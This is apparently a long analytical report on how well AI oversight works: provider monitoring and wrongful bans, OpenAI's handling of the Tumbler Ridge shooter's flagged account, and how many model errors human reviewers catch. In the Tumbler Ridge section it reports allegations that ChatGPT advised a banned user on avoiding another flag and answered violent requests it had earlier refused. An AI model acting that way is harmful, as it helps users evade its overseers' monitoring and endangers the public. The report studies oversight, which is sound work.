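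The reply is also less convincing for rare catastrophes than for fraud. A provider that catches half of all scammers has probably prevented a lot of harm. But Clifford warned in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a survey of safeguards from the time of GPT-4, that with sufficiently powerful models even one case of misuse, such as building a biological weapon, could be catastrophic. In that situation, the main thing to know is whether the provider catches 50% or 99% of attempts.

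### Wrongful bans

Stricter monitoring would catch more misuse but also affect more innocent users. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and earlier editions of that page allow a comparison over two years. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which repeats Anthropic's numbers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
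|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold, while the share of banned users who appealed stayed at around 3.5%. This could mean that a larger share of Anthropic's bans were wrong, or that Anthropic became more generous or more careful in reviewing appeals. The figures don't show which.

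Networks of false accounts also make the 0.4% reversal rate for 2026 look better than it is, because someone running thousands of false identities has little reason to appeal for each one. If most of the 11.4 million accounts belonged to such networks, the error rate among real people could be several times higher.

A banned Claude user can appeal by logging in to the banned account and filling in a form. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* promises a reply as soon as possible but sets no deadline. Consumers banned for breaking Anthropic's usage policy can still download their data. The wait can be more serious for a business. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* warns that a whole company can lose access at once.

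Monitoring is especially likely to flag security researchers by mistake, because testing a client's network involves many of the same steps as attacking it. The improved cyberattack classifiers that Anthropic introduced after the espionage campaign presumably flag some honest testers too. Anthropic's totals don't separate researchers from other banned users, so they can't show how often this happens. The totals also omit people who weren't banned, and so have nothing to appeal, but whose conversations a reviewer read because of a false flag.

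### How to estimate the catch rate

Planted test accounts would provide the most direct estimate. A provider could pay outside testers to open accounts the way abusers do, for example through resellers, and to carry out realistic but harmless projects, such as an attack on a network built for the test. Reviewers would not know which accounts belonged to testers. If the testers ran 50 projects and monitoring caught 30, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

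The testers should also record how far each project had got before the ban, because a simple catch rate counts a fraudster caught after three messages the same as one caught after 3,000. The results would apply only to the kinds of misuse that the testers imitated, so the provider would need to report them separately for fraud, hacking and other categories.

Police, security companies and victims sometimes discover AI-assisted crimes on their own, and a provider could estimate how much misuse its monitoring catches by checking whether it had already flagged the accounts involved. Suppose outsiders trace 40 attacks to its model and it had already flagged 10 of them. Its catch rate for such attacks would be about 25%. If it had caught 100 attacks in total, the actual number of attacks would be around 400.

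This calculation assumes that the provider is no more likely to find attacks that outsiders found than attacks they missed. Clumsy attackers are easier for everyone to find, so the method would tend to overstate the catch rate. The provider and the outsiders would also have to work separately, but they currently share tips. In July 2026, for instance, Microsoft's threat researchers described a technique for attacking hotel guests through the WiFi, which Anthropic had also seen a Russian espionage group use. The case would count only if Microsoft had found it without Anthropic's help. The provider would also have to check its logs before deleting them, which for unflagged conversations often means within 30 days.

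A provider can also search old traffic again with a better method and count what its routine monitoring missed. Anthropic did something similar when it searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science but some with possible military uses. It did not report how many of these efforts its monitoring had already flagged.

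## What does the Tumbler Ridge shooting show about acting on flagged chats?

Finding a dangerous user protects people only if the provider then acts effectively. In June 2025, OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned a ChatGPT user's account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Providers rarely explain their failures in much detail, but a government and dozens of plaintiffs have pressed OpenAI about this one, so it is possible to see roughly where its safeguards failed.

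### From the flag to the attack

The user described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and OpenAI's automated system flagged the posts and passed them to staff. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Management decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. The US magazine Mother Jones (2026) noted that OpenAI later confirmed this sequence of events.

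The user opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at her former school, and died by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

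### The threshold for telling the police

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting two weeks after the attack. After the meeting, on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. The account did break the rules, but OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral.

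OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria so that they can cover a user who is dangerous but never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under these criteria if it found that account today.

The old rule evidently gave those three details a lot of weight. That was a mistake, because someone can rehearse an attack with a chatbot without telling it the date.

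The new rule still refers to imminence. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In June 2025, the attack was eight months away. Imminence is a sensible test for whether to send officers immediately, but a poor one for whether to tell the police at all, because they have the most time to intervene when a plan is slow. If the shooter's account would qualify under the new rule, OpenAI must now be reading "imminent" quite loosely.

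OpenAI's claim that it would refer the account today is also hard to judge, because its staff now know that a shooting followed. A fairer test would be to mix the June 2025 conversations with those of other users banned for violent content, and ask reviewers who don't recognise them to apply the new criteria. OpenAI has not reported doing this.

O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI may have changed some of its criteria before the shooting. If so, it could have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. The letter doesn't mention any such check. Rereading old cases takes less work than finding new ones, because reviewers have already picked the old ones out of the traffic.

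### What the lawsuits allege

Families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI in April 2026, and thirty people who had been at the school sued in September. Bond (2026) reported their claims for the US broadcaster NPR in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, Canada's national police. The September plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approved the decision.

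British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff, and that it relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a complaint that mentions two rejected recommendations.

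OpenAI disputes this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs had been involved in the original decision, and denied that politics or public relations played a part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral.

The other allegations concern ChatGPT's answers. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, interviewed Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who had read large parts of the chats. Follman reported that the user told ChatGPT about the ban, and that ChatGPT explained the reason for it and advised the user on how to avoid another flag. He also found that ChatGPT refused some violent requests but later answered similar ones. An amended lawsuit claims that the attacker played out the attack dozens of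 times in these chats, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026).

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. When it asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits in December, it said that ChatGPT had refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reported. These counts are weak evidence of the model's safety without the number of violent requests it answered. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reported that a federal judge had ordered the release of the records with most redactions removed, so outsiders may soon be able to make their own count.

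### Where the safeguards failed

Detection worked on the first account. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it worked on the second, because OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its systems had ever flagged that account. The company says it was unaware of the account until after the shooting. Perhaps nothing on the account raised a flag, or perhaps something did and nobody reviewed it.

OpenAI's defence of its model makes its monitoring look worse. Its court filing describes a string of cautious answers after updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025. The first account was gone by then, so these answers must have been on the second. Each refusal or deflection of a violent request is a warning sign that the provider gets without extra work. If hundreds of the 1,800 refusals came from the second account and no person ever looked at it, OpenAI's detection process failed.

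The decision not to call the police was a failure of judgement within the review process, and it was wrong by OpenAI's current criteria. The remedy depends on disputed facts. If the reviewers saw no imminent threat, the rule for calling the police was too strict, and OpenAI has since changed it. If they saw one and executives overruled them, a better rule won't help much, because executives can overrule that too. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

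OpenAI has more or less conceded that it failed to follow up on the banned user. It had a system for spotting people who return after a ban for violent content, but the system missed this user. A ban is also a poor response to this kind of danger. It deprives a fraudster of a tool for writing fraudulent messages, but nobody needs a chatbot to attack a school, so the ban left the danger in place. It also made OpenAI lose track of the user.

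ChatGPT's replies depend mainly on how OpenAI trained the model, so a larger review team wouldn't have changed them. But if ChatGPT did advise the user on avoiding flags, a fault in the model also weakened the monitoring meant to catch what the model let through.

### What OpenAI changed

Altman apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). In September, Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

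Canadian officials had warned in February that they would regulate OpenAI if it didn't change its practices. In O'Leary's letter, the company promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violence.

In July, OpenAI said it would tell parents when their child breaks its rules on violence (Moon, *OpenAI Will Start Notifying Parents If Their Teen Has Been Kicked Off*, 2026). A notice to parents reaches someone who knows the child, and it does less damage than a police visit if the reviewers are wrong. But it works only if the parent and child have linked their accounts. OpenAI introduced its parental controls in September 2025 (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026), three months after it banned the attacker's first account.

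Further changes in October dealt mainly with the model's answers. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that this applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so historians and journalists will get less detail too. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons, even if the question looks harmless. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

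In its October announcement, OpenAI also reported making more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline. It didn't publish a figure for any earlier quarter, the number of cases it considered, or how many referrals led to an arrest. Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about two a day, or one for every 4.5 million of the 900 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in February. These rates don't show whether OpenAI now refers too many people or too few.

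OpenAI already publishes exact counts of some reports and requests. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments for data. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo found no commitment to break down the referrals or publish error rates.

### The people who read the flags

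OpenAI said in 2025 that "a small team" reviews the conversations of users who seem to intend harm to others, according to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of messages and cannot keep up.

Workload doesn't seem to have been the problem in June 2025, since staff read the chats and argued about them. It may have mattered more for the second account, if that account was ever flagged.

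The looser criteria also make each case take longer to review. A reviewer could once close a case because the user had named no target or date, but now has to assess the person. Suppose OpenAI investigates ten accounts for every one it refers, at two hours per account. Two hundred referrals a quarter would then take 4,000 hours, or about ten people working on cases for six hours a day. A company of OpenAI's size can afford that. Doing the first reading of all the flags, most of which are false, is probably a greater burden.

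### Reporting too few people or too many

Tumbler Ridge is a single case that became known because it ended in a massacre, so it is a weaker argument for reporting more people than it seems. Users who described similar scenes, lost their accounts and never hurt anyone don't appear in the news. OpenAI hasn't published how many people it banned for violent content without telling the police, so outsiders can't estimate how many harmless people a looser reporting rule would affect.

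A simple calculation helps to show what the disagreement is about. A referral is worthwhile on average if

chance of an attack × chance that the referral prevents it × harm of the attack > chance of no attack × harm of a wrongful referral

Suppose an attack does 10,000 units of harm. A wrongful referral might do 1 unit if it means an awkward visit from a police officer, or an average of 50 if some of the people reported end up in jail.

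| Average harm of a wrongful referral | Chance that a referral prevents the attack | Refer if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1% | About 1 in 100 |
| 50 | 10% | About 1 in 20 |
| 50 | 1% | 1 in 3 |

Judging by these figures, which are invented, requiring credible and imminent planning before a referral makes sense only if the police can rarely prevent an attack and wrongful referrals often do serious harm. If the police handle such reports gently and well, a provider should refer people who will almost certainly never hurt anyone. The calculation leaves out some drawbacks. Thousands of weak reports would take up police time and make each report less likely to prevent anything. People troubled by violent thoughts might stop talking about them, or take them to a model that nobody monitors.

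It is unclear how much a referral would have achieved in Tumbler Ridge. The local police already knew the attacker. They had visited the home over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it, according to the San Francisco news site SFist (2026). A warning from OpenAI might have persuaded them to take the case more seriously, or it might have added little to what they already suspected.

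A Brazilian case gives some idea of what a referral can do to the person reported. OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. Investigators accused the man of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says the man is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, leaving out the replies was bad practice, because a violent sentence can look quite different next to the question it answered.

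OpenAI cited the case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. The referral may well have saved a child's life, but no court has established that the man meant what he wrote. Rijo's dates also put the arrest at around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 OpenAI made in the following quarter.

In court, OpenAI argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" about a patient who threatens an identifiable person. The comparison favours OpenAI in one respect, because a therapist can ask the patient what a remark meant. A reviewer has only the log, and so will more often report harmless users and miss dangerous ones.

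Better follow-up would reduce both kinds of mistake. In June 2025, the reviewers had several days of violent scenarios as evidence. If OpenAI had linked the second account to the first, the reviewers would have seen the same interest continue for months after the ban, up to the day of the attack. This much stronger evidence might have met even the old threshold.

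## How many model errors do human reviewers catch?

Unlike the reviewers at OpenAI, who read past conversations for signs of danger, most people who check a model's work look for mistakes before anyone uses the output. How many they catch depends heavily on the task. When Biro and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to check AI-drafted replies to patients, the doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, found that professional transcriptionists removed about nine tenths of the mistakes that could have affected a patient's care. The transcriptionists had two advantages that a doctor reading a model's draft usually lacks. They could compare the text with a recording, and many of the mistakes were plain nonsense.

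Much of the careful evidence comes from medicine, so the figures may not carry over to law or programming.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can lead a person to follow wrong advice or miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by an AI. The experimenters had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

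Those suggestions were single ratings, whereas a language model writes whole paragraphs in which the wrong sentences read as smoothly as the right ones. Clumsy wording or a muddled argument in a colleague's letter may prompt the reader to look more closely, but a model's text rarely has these signs. This is a plausible reason why fluent text is hard to check, although few experiments have isolated it.

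People also defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A doctor who wants to verify a drafted reply has to open the patient's record, which uses up the time the draft was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI drafts with real correspondence from 10,105 patients. The study concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing the reply themselves.

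Omissions are harder for reviewers to catch than wrong statements. A reviewer who knows the subject may notice a wrong statement just by reading the output. To notice an omission, the reviewer has to work out what a complete answer would contain, which is close to doing the whole task again.

Omissions are also common. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write up medical consultations, reports invented content in 1.47% of sentences in the notes and omissions of 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts. The invented sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment in 44% of cases, compared with 16.7% for the omissions.

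When models give medical advice, most of their potentially severe errors seem to be omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real questions from family doctors to specialists. Expert physicians had rated thousands of possible actions that a system could recommend or avoid. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. The scoring often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. This probably inflates the share of omissions, though a patient may also miss an implied instruction.

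### Doctors checking replies to patients

Biro and colleagues recruited 20 primary care doctors around Baltimore and Washington. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a serious error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelled medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

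In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one addressed all four. Only five noticed the error in the draft about a sick child.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% edited a faulty draft but left the error in. Hospitals should therefore be cautious about counting edits as proof of careful review, since a doctor may soften the greeting or tidy a sentence and still overlook the blood clot.

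Ninety per cent of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use, so reviewers' opinions of a tool's safety are evidently a poor guide to whether it is safe.

The experiment was small, and no real patient was at risk, which may have made the doctors less careful than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, probably a much higher share than in a tool that hospitals would keep using. Biro and colleagues suspected that the sound drafts had already made the doctors less vigilant, and rarer errors might make them even less so. The experiment also had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their replies from scratch, and some doctors might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without a faulty draft. The experiment therefore shows how badly the doctors checked the drafts, but not how many mistakes the drafts added.

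*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York for ten months and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts in their daily work. Discarding most drafts limits the number of errors that can reach patients, but the low usage rate is weak evidence of how carefully staff read the drafts they kept.

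### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that shows its sources is easier to check. They used a system called CORA, which searches medical texts for passages relevant to a question. A language model then answers from those passages and cites them.

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, which gave 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone. CORA then showed its own answer and the passages it cited. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their original answer.

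Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. To see what lay behind the average, Chanda and colleagues used two measures:

relative AI reliance = share of decisions in which the physician switched to the model's answer, out of those where the physician was wrong at first and the model was right

relative self-reliance = share of decisions in which the physician kept the original answer, out of those where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong

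A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both measures. The physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6%. Had they always accepted the model's answer, they would have scored zero on self-reliance, so they were using some judgement.

The scores changed sharply with the citations.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
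| Model wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians resisted wrong answers 92% of the time when no citation seemed to support them, but only 34.8% of the time when one did. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without establishing the answer. The cited passages were genuine, unlike the model-invented cases that have appeared in court briefs, so looking them up would not have exposed the mistake.

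The figures on resistance are based on 25 and 23 decisions. The plausible ranges are 17% to 53% for the lower figure and 79% to 100% for the higher one, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably, in which case that judgment partly reflected their deference instead of causing it.

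CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had the right answer in 48 of these before they saw CORA's answer and in 31 afterwards, so they would have done better on these decisions without it. These published counts also suggest that the physicians caught roughly 34% of the model's errors, almost the same share as in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. The agreement is partly luck, since the tasks were so different.

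Chanda and colleagues also compared five underlying models, with no physicians involved. One set of questions came from case reports published after the models were trained, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

| Model | Right answers without search | Right answers with CORA's search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 55.1% | 65.0% |
| Llama 4 | 51.3% | 62.2% |
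| Qwen 2.5 | 46.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 37.5% | 60.2% |

GPT-5 did better without any sources than every other model did with them. The comparison covers only the 437 of 998 questions for which the search found enough material, so if anything it overstates how much the search helps. The physicians worked with Llama 4 because a hospital can run it on its own machines and keep patient data in-house. A stronger model would have given them fewer errors to catch. It is unknown whether they would have caught a larger or smaller share of those errors, and a stronger model's mistakes could well be more convincing.

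### Doctors with AI against AI alone

In most trials, a doctor working with a model does worse than the model alone, which would not happen if doctors kept the model's good answers and fixed its bad ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than they did. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that in a later trial, which tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and care, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

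In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had a customised GPT-4 write a comparison of its assessment with the clinician's, pointing out where they disagreed. The 70 clinicians who took part scored close to the model. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors complex kidney cases and let about half of them see GPT-5's suggestions.

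| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who answered first | 87% to 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama 4 with search | 70.8% | 82.6% | About 87.5%, calculated from the counts |

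The scores in different rows measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the gap between the assisted doctors and the model may be due to chance.

Much of the gap comes from doctors rejecting good advice. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 suggested the right diagnosis in 178 cases that the doctor had got wrong, but the doctors accepted it in only 85. If the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment had been reviewing CORA's answers for release, they would have fixed 31 wrong answers and replaced or rejected 67 right ones.

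Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with the newer GPT-5.4. In a trial with 101 physicians, access to the model improved treatment plans, but the physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the model per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and the model's own. So the physicians knew things that the model missed, which is the best argument in these trials for keeping them involved.

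Bentegeac and colleagues reported that only one of 69 right answers became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. This figure probably overstates how well doctors resist bad advice. The 69 appear to be all the answers that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 agreed, so most of these doctors had no bad advice to resist. An answer also counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three, so a doctor could add the model's wrong diagnosis to the list without dropping the right one.

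These trials undermine the assumption that adding a human check can only help, but they don't show that hospitals should remove the doctor. The cases were tidy written summaries, while a real doctor has to examine the patient, ask the right questions and notice what isn't in the notes. Average scores are also a poor measure of rare disasters, which a reviewer might prevent even while making the typical answer slightly worse.

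### Where checking works

O'Kane and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which human review cut the share of medical notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The study predates today's language models. Its notes were dictated in 2016 and transcribed by speech recognition software.

Zhou and colleagues compared 217 notes with the original recordings at each stage. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care.

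| Stage | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 468 | 63.6% |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists, who correct text for a living, removed about 91% of the significant errors. The doctors, who fit this work in between patients, then removed about half of those that remained.

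The task was also much easier than reviewing a model's advice. The recording showed what the doctor had said, so nobody had to judge whether it was good medicine. Many errors were obvious. In one note, the software had turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated".

Even here, reviewers missed omissions slightly more often than other errors. Missing words made up 34.7% of all errors in the software's text and 40.5% of those in the signed notes. One prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, lost the abbreviation for "as needed". The sentence still read well without it, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

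A company that wants similar results from people reviewing a language model's output could try to recreate these conditions. A tool that summarises consultations can play back the part of the recording behind each sentence. A reply about a drug dose can show the relevant line of the patient's record beside it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easier than doing the task alone. Otherwise, explanations can increase it. These methods don't help much when advice leaves something out, because the reviewer has no sentence to trace back to a source.

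### What a low catch rate means

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch a third of the errors, they stop about 17 and miss the other 33. The share of wrong outputs falls from 5% to 3.3%, but a customer who hears that "a human checks every answer" probably expects fewer errors than that.

Reviewers can also make correct answers wrong. If they did this to 17 of the 950 correct answers, or fewer than one in fifty, they would introduce as many errors as the 17 they stop. Companies that measure only the errors caught would not detect the new ones.

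How many errors reviewers catch also depends on how much time they have for each output. If a careful check takes five minutes, checking 1,000 outputs takes about 83 hours. If a company gives its reviewers only 20 hours in total, they have to skim.

### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Psychologists have tried to counter automation bias by making people decide before they see what the machine recommends. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. A reviewer who has already written down "possible blood clot" is more likely to notice that the model's draft doesn't mention one.

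Having reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the model's doesn't solve the problem. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment all did this, and they still gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the wrong one. The doctors in the kidney trial also answered first, and then ignored more than half of the good suggestions they could have used. Committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it, whether or not it is right.

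Everett and colleagues tested whether clinicians do better seeing the model's opinion before or after giving their own answer. Those who saw it first scored 85% overall and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But the model was right most of the time, so relying on it more would tend to raise clinicians' scores. Testing how well clinicians catch errors would require a model that is wrong more often or deliberately made to give wrong answers.

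In the transcripts from this trial, the model's supposedly independent opinion also appeared to drift towards the doctor's when it had already been given the doctor's answer. A model used for a second opinion should therefore give its own answer before it receives the doctor's.

Writing an answer before seeing the model's is less useful for drafting, because a doctor who has written a reply no longer needs a draft. The doctor could instead read the patient's message and note anything urgent before the draft appears. This takes a few seconds and is aimed at omissions, which reviewers find hardest to see, but it needs testing.

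### Planting errors

A company can test its reviewers by adding known errors to their work and counting how many they find, much as it can test log monitoring with planted test accounts. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. The experiment by Biro and colleagues was a one-off test of this kind, but a hospital could run one continuously.

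If a doctor reviews 50 drafts a day and one of them contains a planted error, the hospital has 60 results after 60 working days. If the doctor catches 20 of the 60 errors, the estimated catch rate is 33%, give or take 12 percentage points. Pooling results from several doctors would give a usable estimate within weeks. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because reviewers would see mistakes more often and hear about the ones they missed.

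If a reviewer approves a planted error, the software has to stop it from reaching a patient. The planted errors must also resemble the model's real ones. If the hospital plants only misspelled drug names, its doctors will become good at finding only that kind of error. It should also plant omissions, by deleting a warning from a correct draft.

This method mainly measures how well review works. If the catch rate is 33%, the hospital still has to find out how to raise it, but it would know that its main safeguard misses most errors.

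### Second readers

If a second reviewer independently catches a third of the 33 errors that the first one missed, 22 remain. The second reviewer will probably do worse than that, because the errors the first one missed are harder to catch, and each reviewer may be less careful knowing that the other is also checking.

Having two people review the dictated notes worked well partly because they had different strengths. The transcriptionists knew how to correct text, and the doctors knew their patients. Two tired doctors reading the same fluent draft are more likely to miss the same errors.

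The second reader can be another model. Wu and colleagues had AI systems check each other's medical advice and found that this reduced the potential for harm only with some combinations of models. The final reviewer had to be a strong model, and teams of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work, presumably because their mistakes differed. Such a check costs little and isn't affected by fatigue. It might be especially good for catching omissions, since the second model can write its own answer from scratch and list whatever the first one left out. A person could then decide which omissions matter.

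### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Reviewers who read fewer outputs can read each one more carefully. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School to let the AI read the cases it is confident about and have clinicians handle the rest, with AI help only where they are unsure themselves. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, AI assistance did not improve accuracy on average, because the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's advice. The assistance helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while advice the AI was unsure about made readings worse.

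The benefit depends on how well the model can identify outputs that may be wrong. If it marks 200 of the 1,000 outputs in the example as uncertain, reviewers who check only those have five times as long for each and might catch two thirds of the errors among them.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads all 1,000 and catches a third | 17 | 33 |
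| A second reviewer catches a third of the rest | 28 | 22 |
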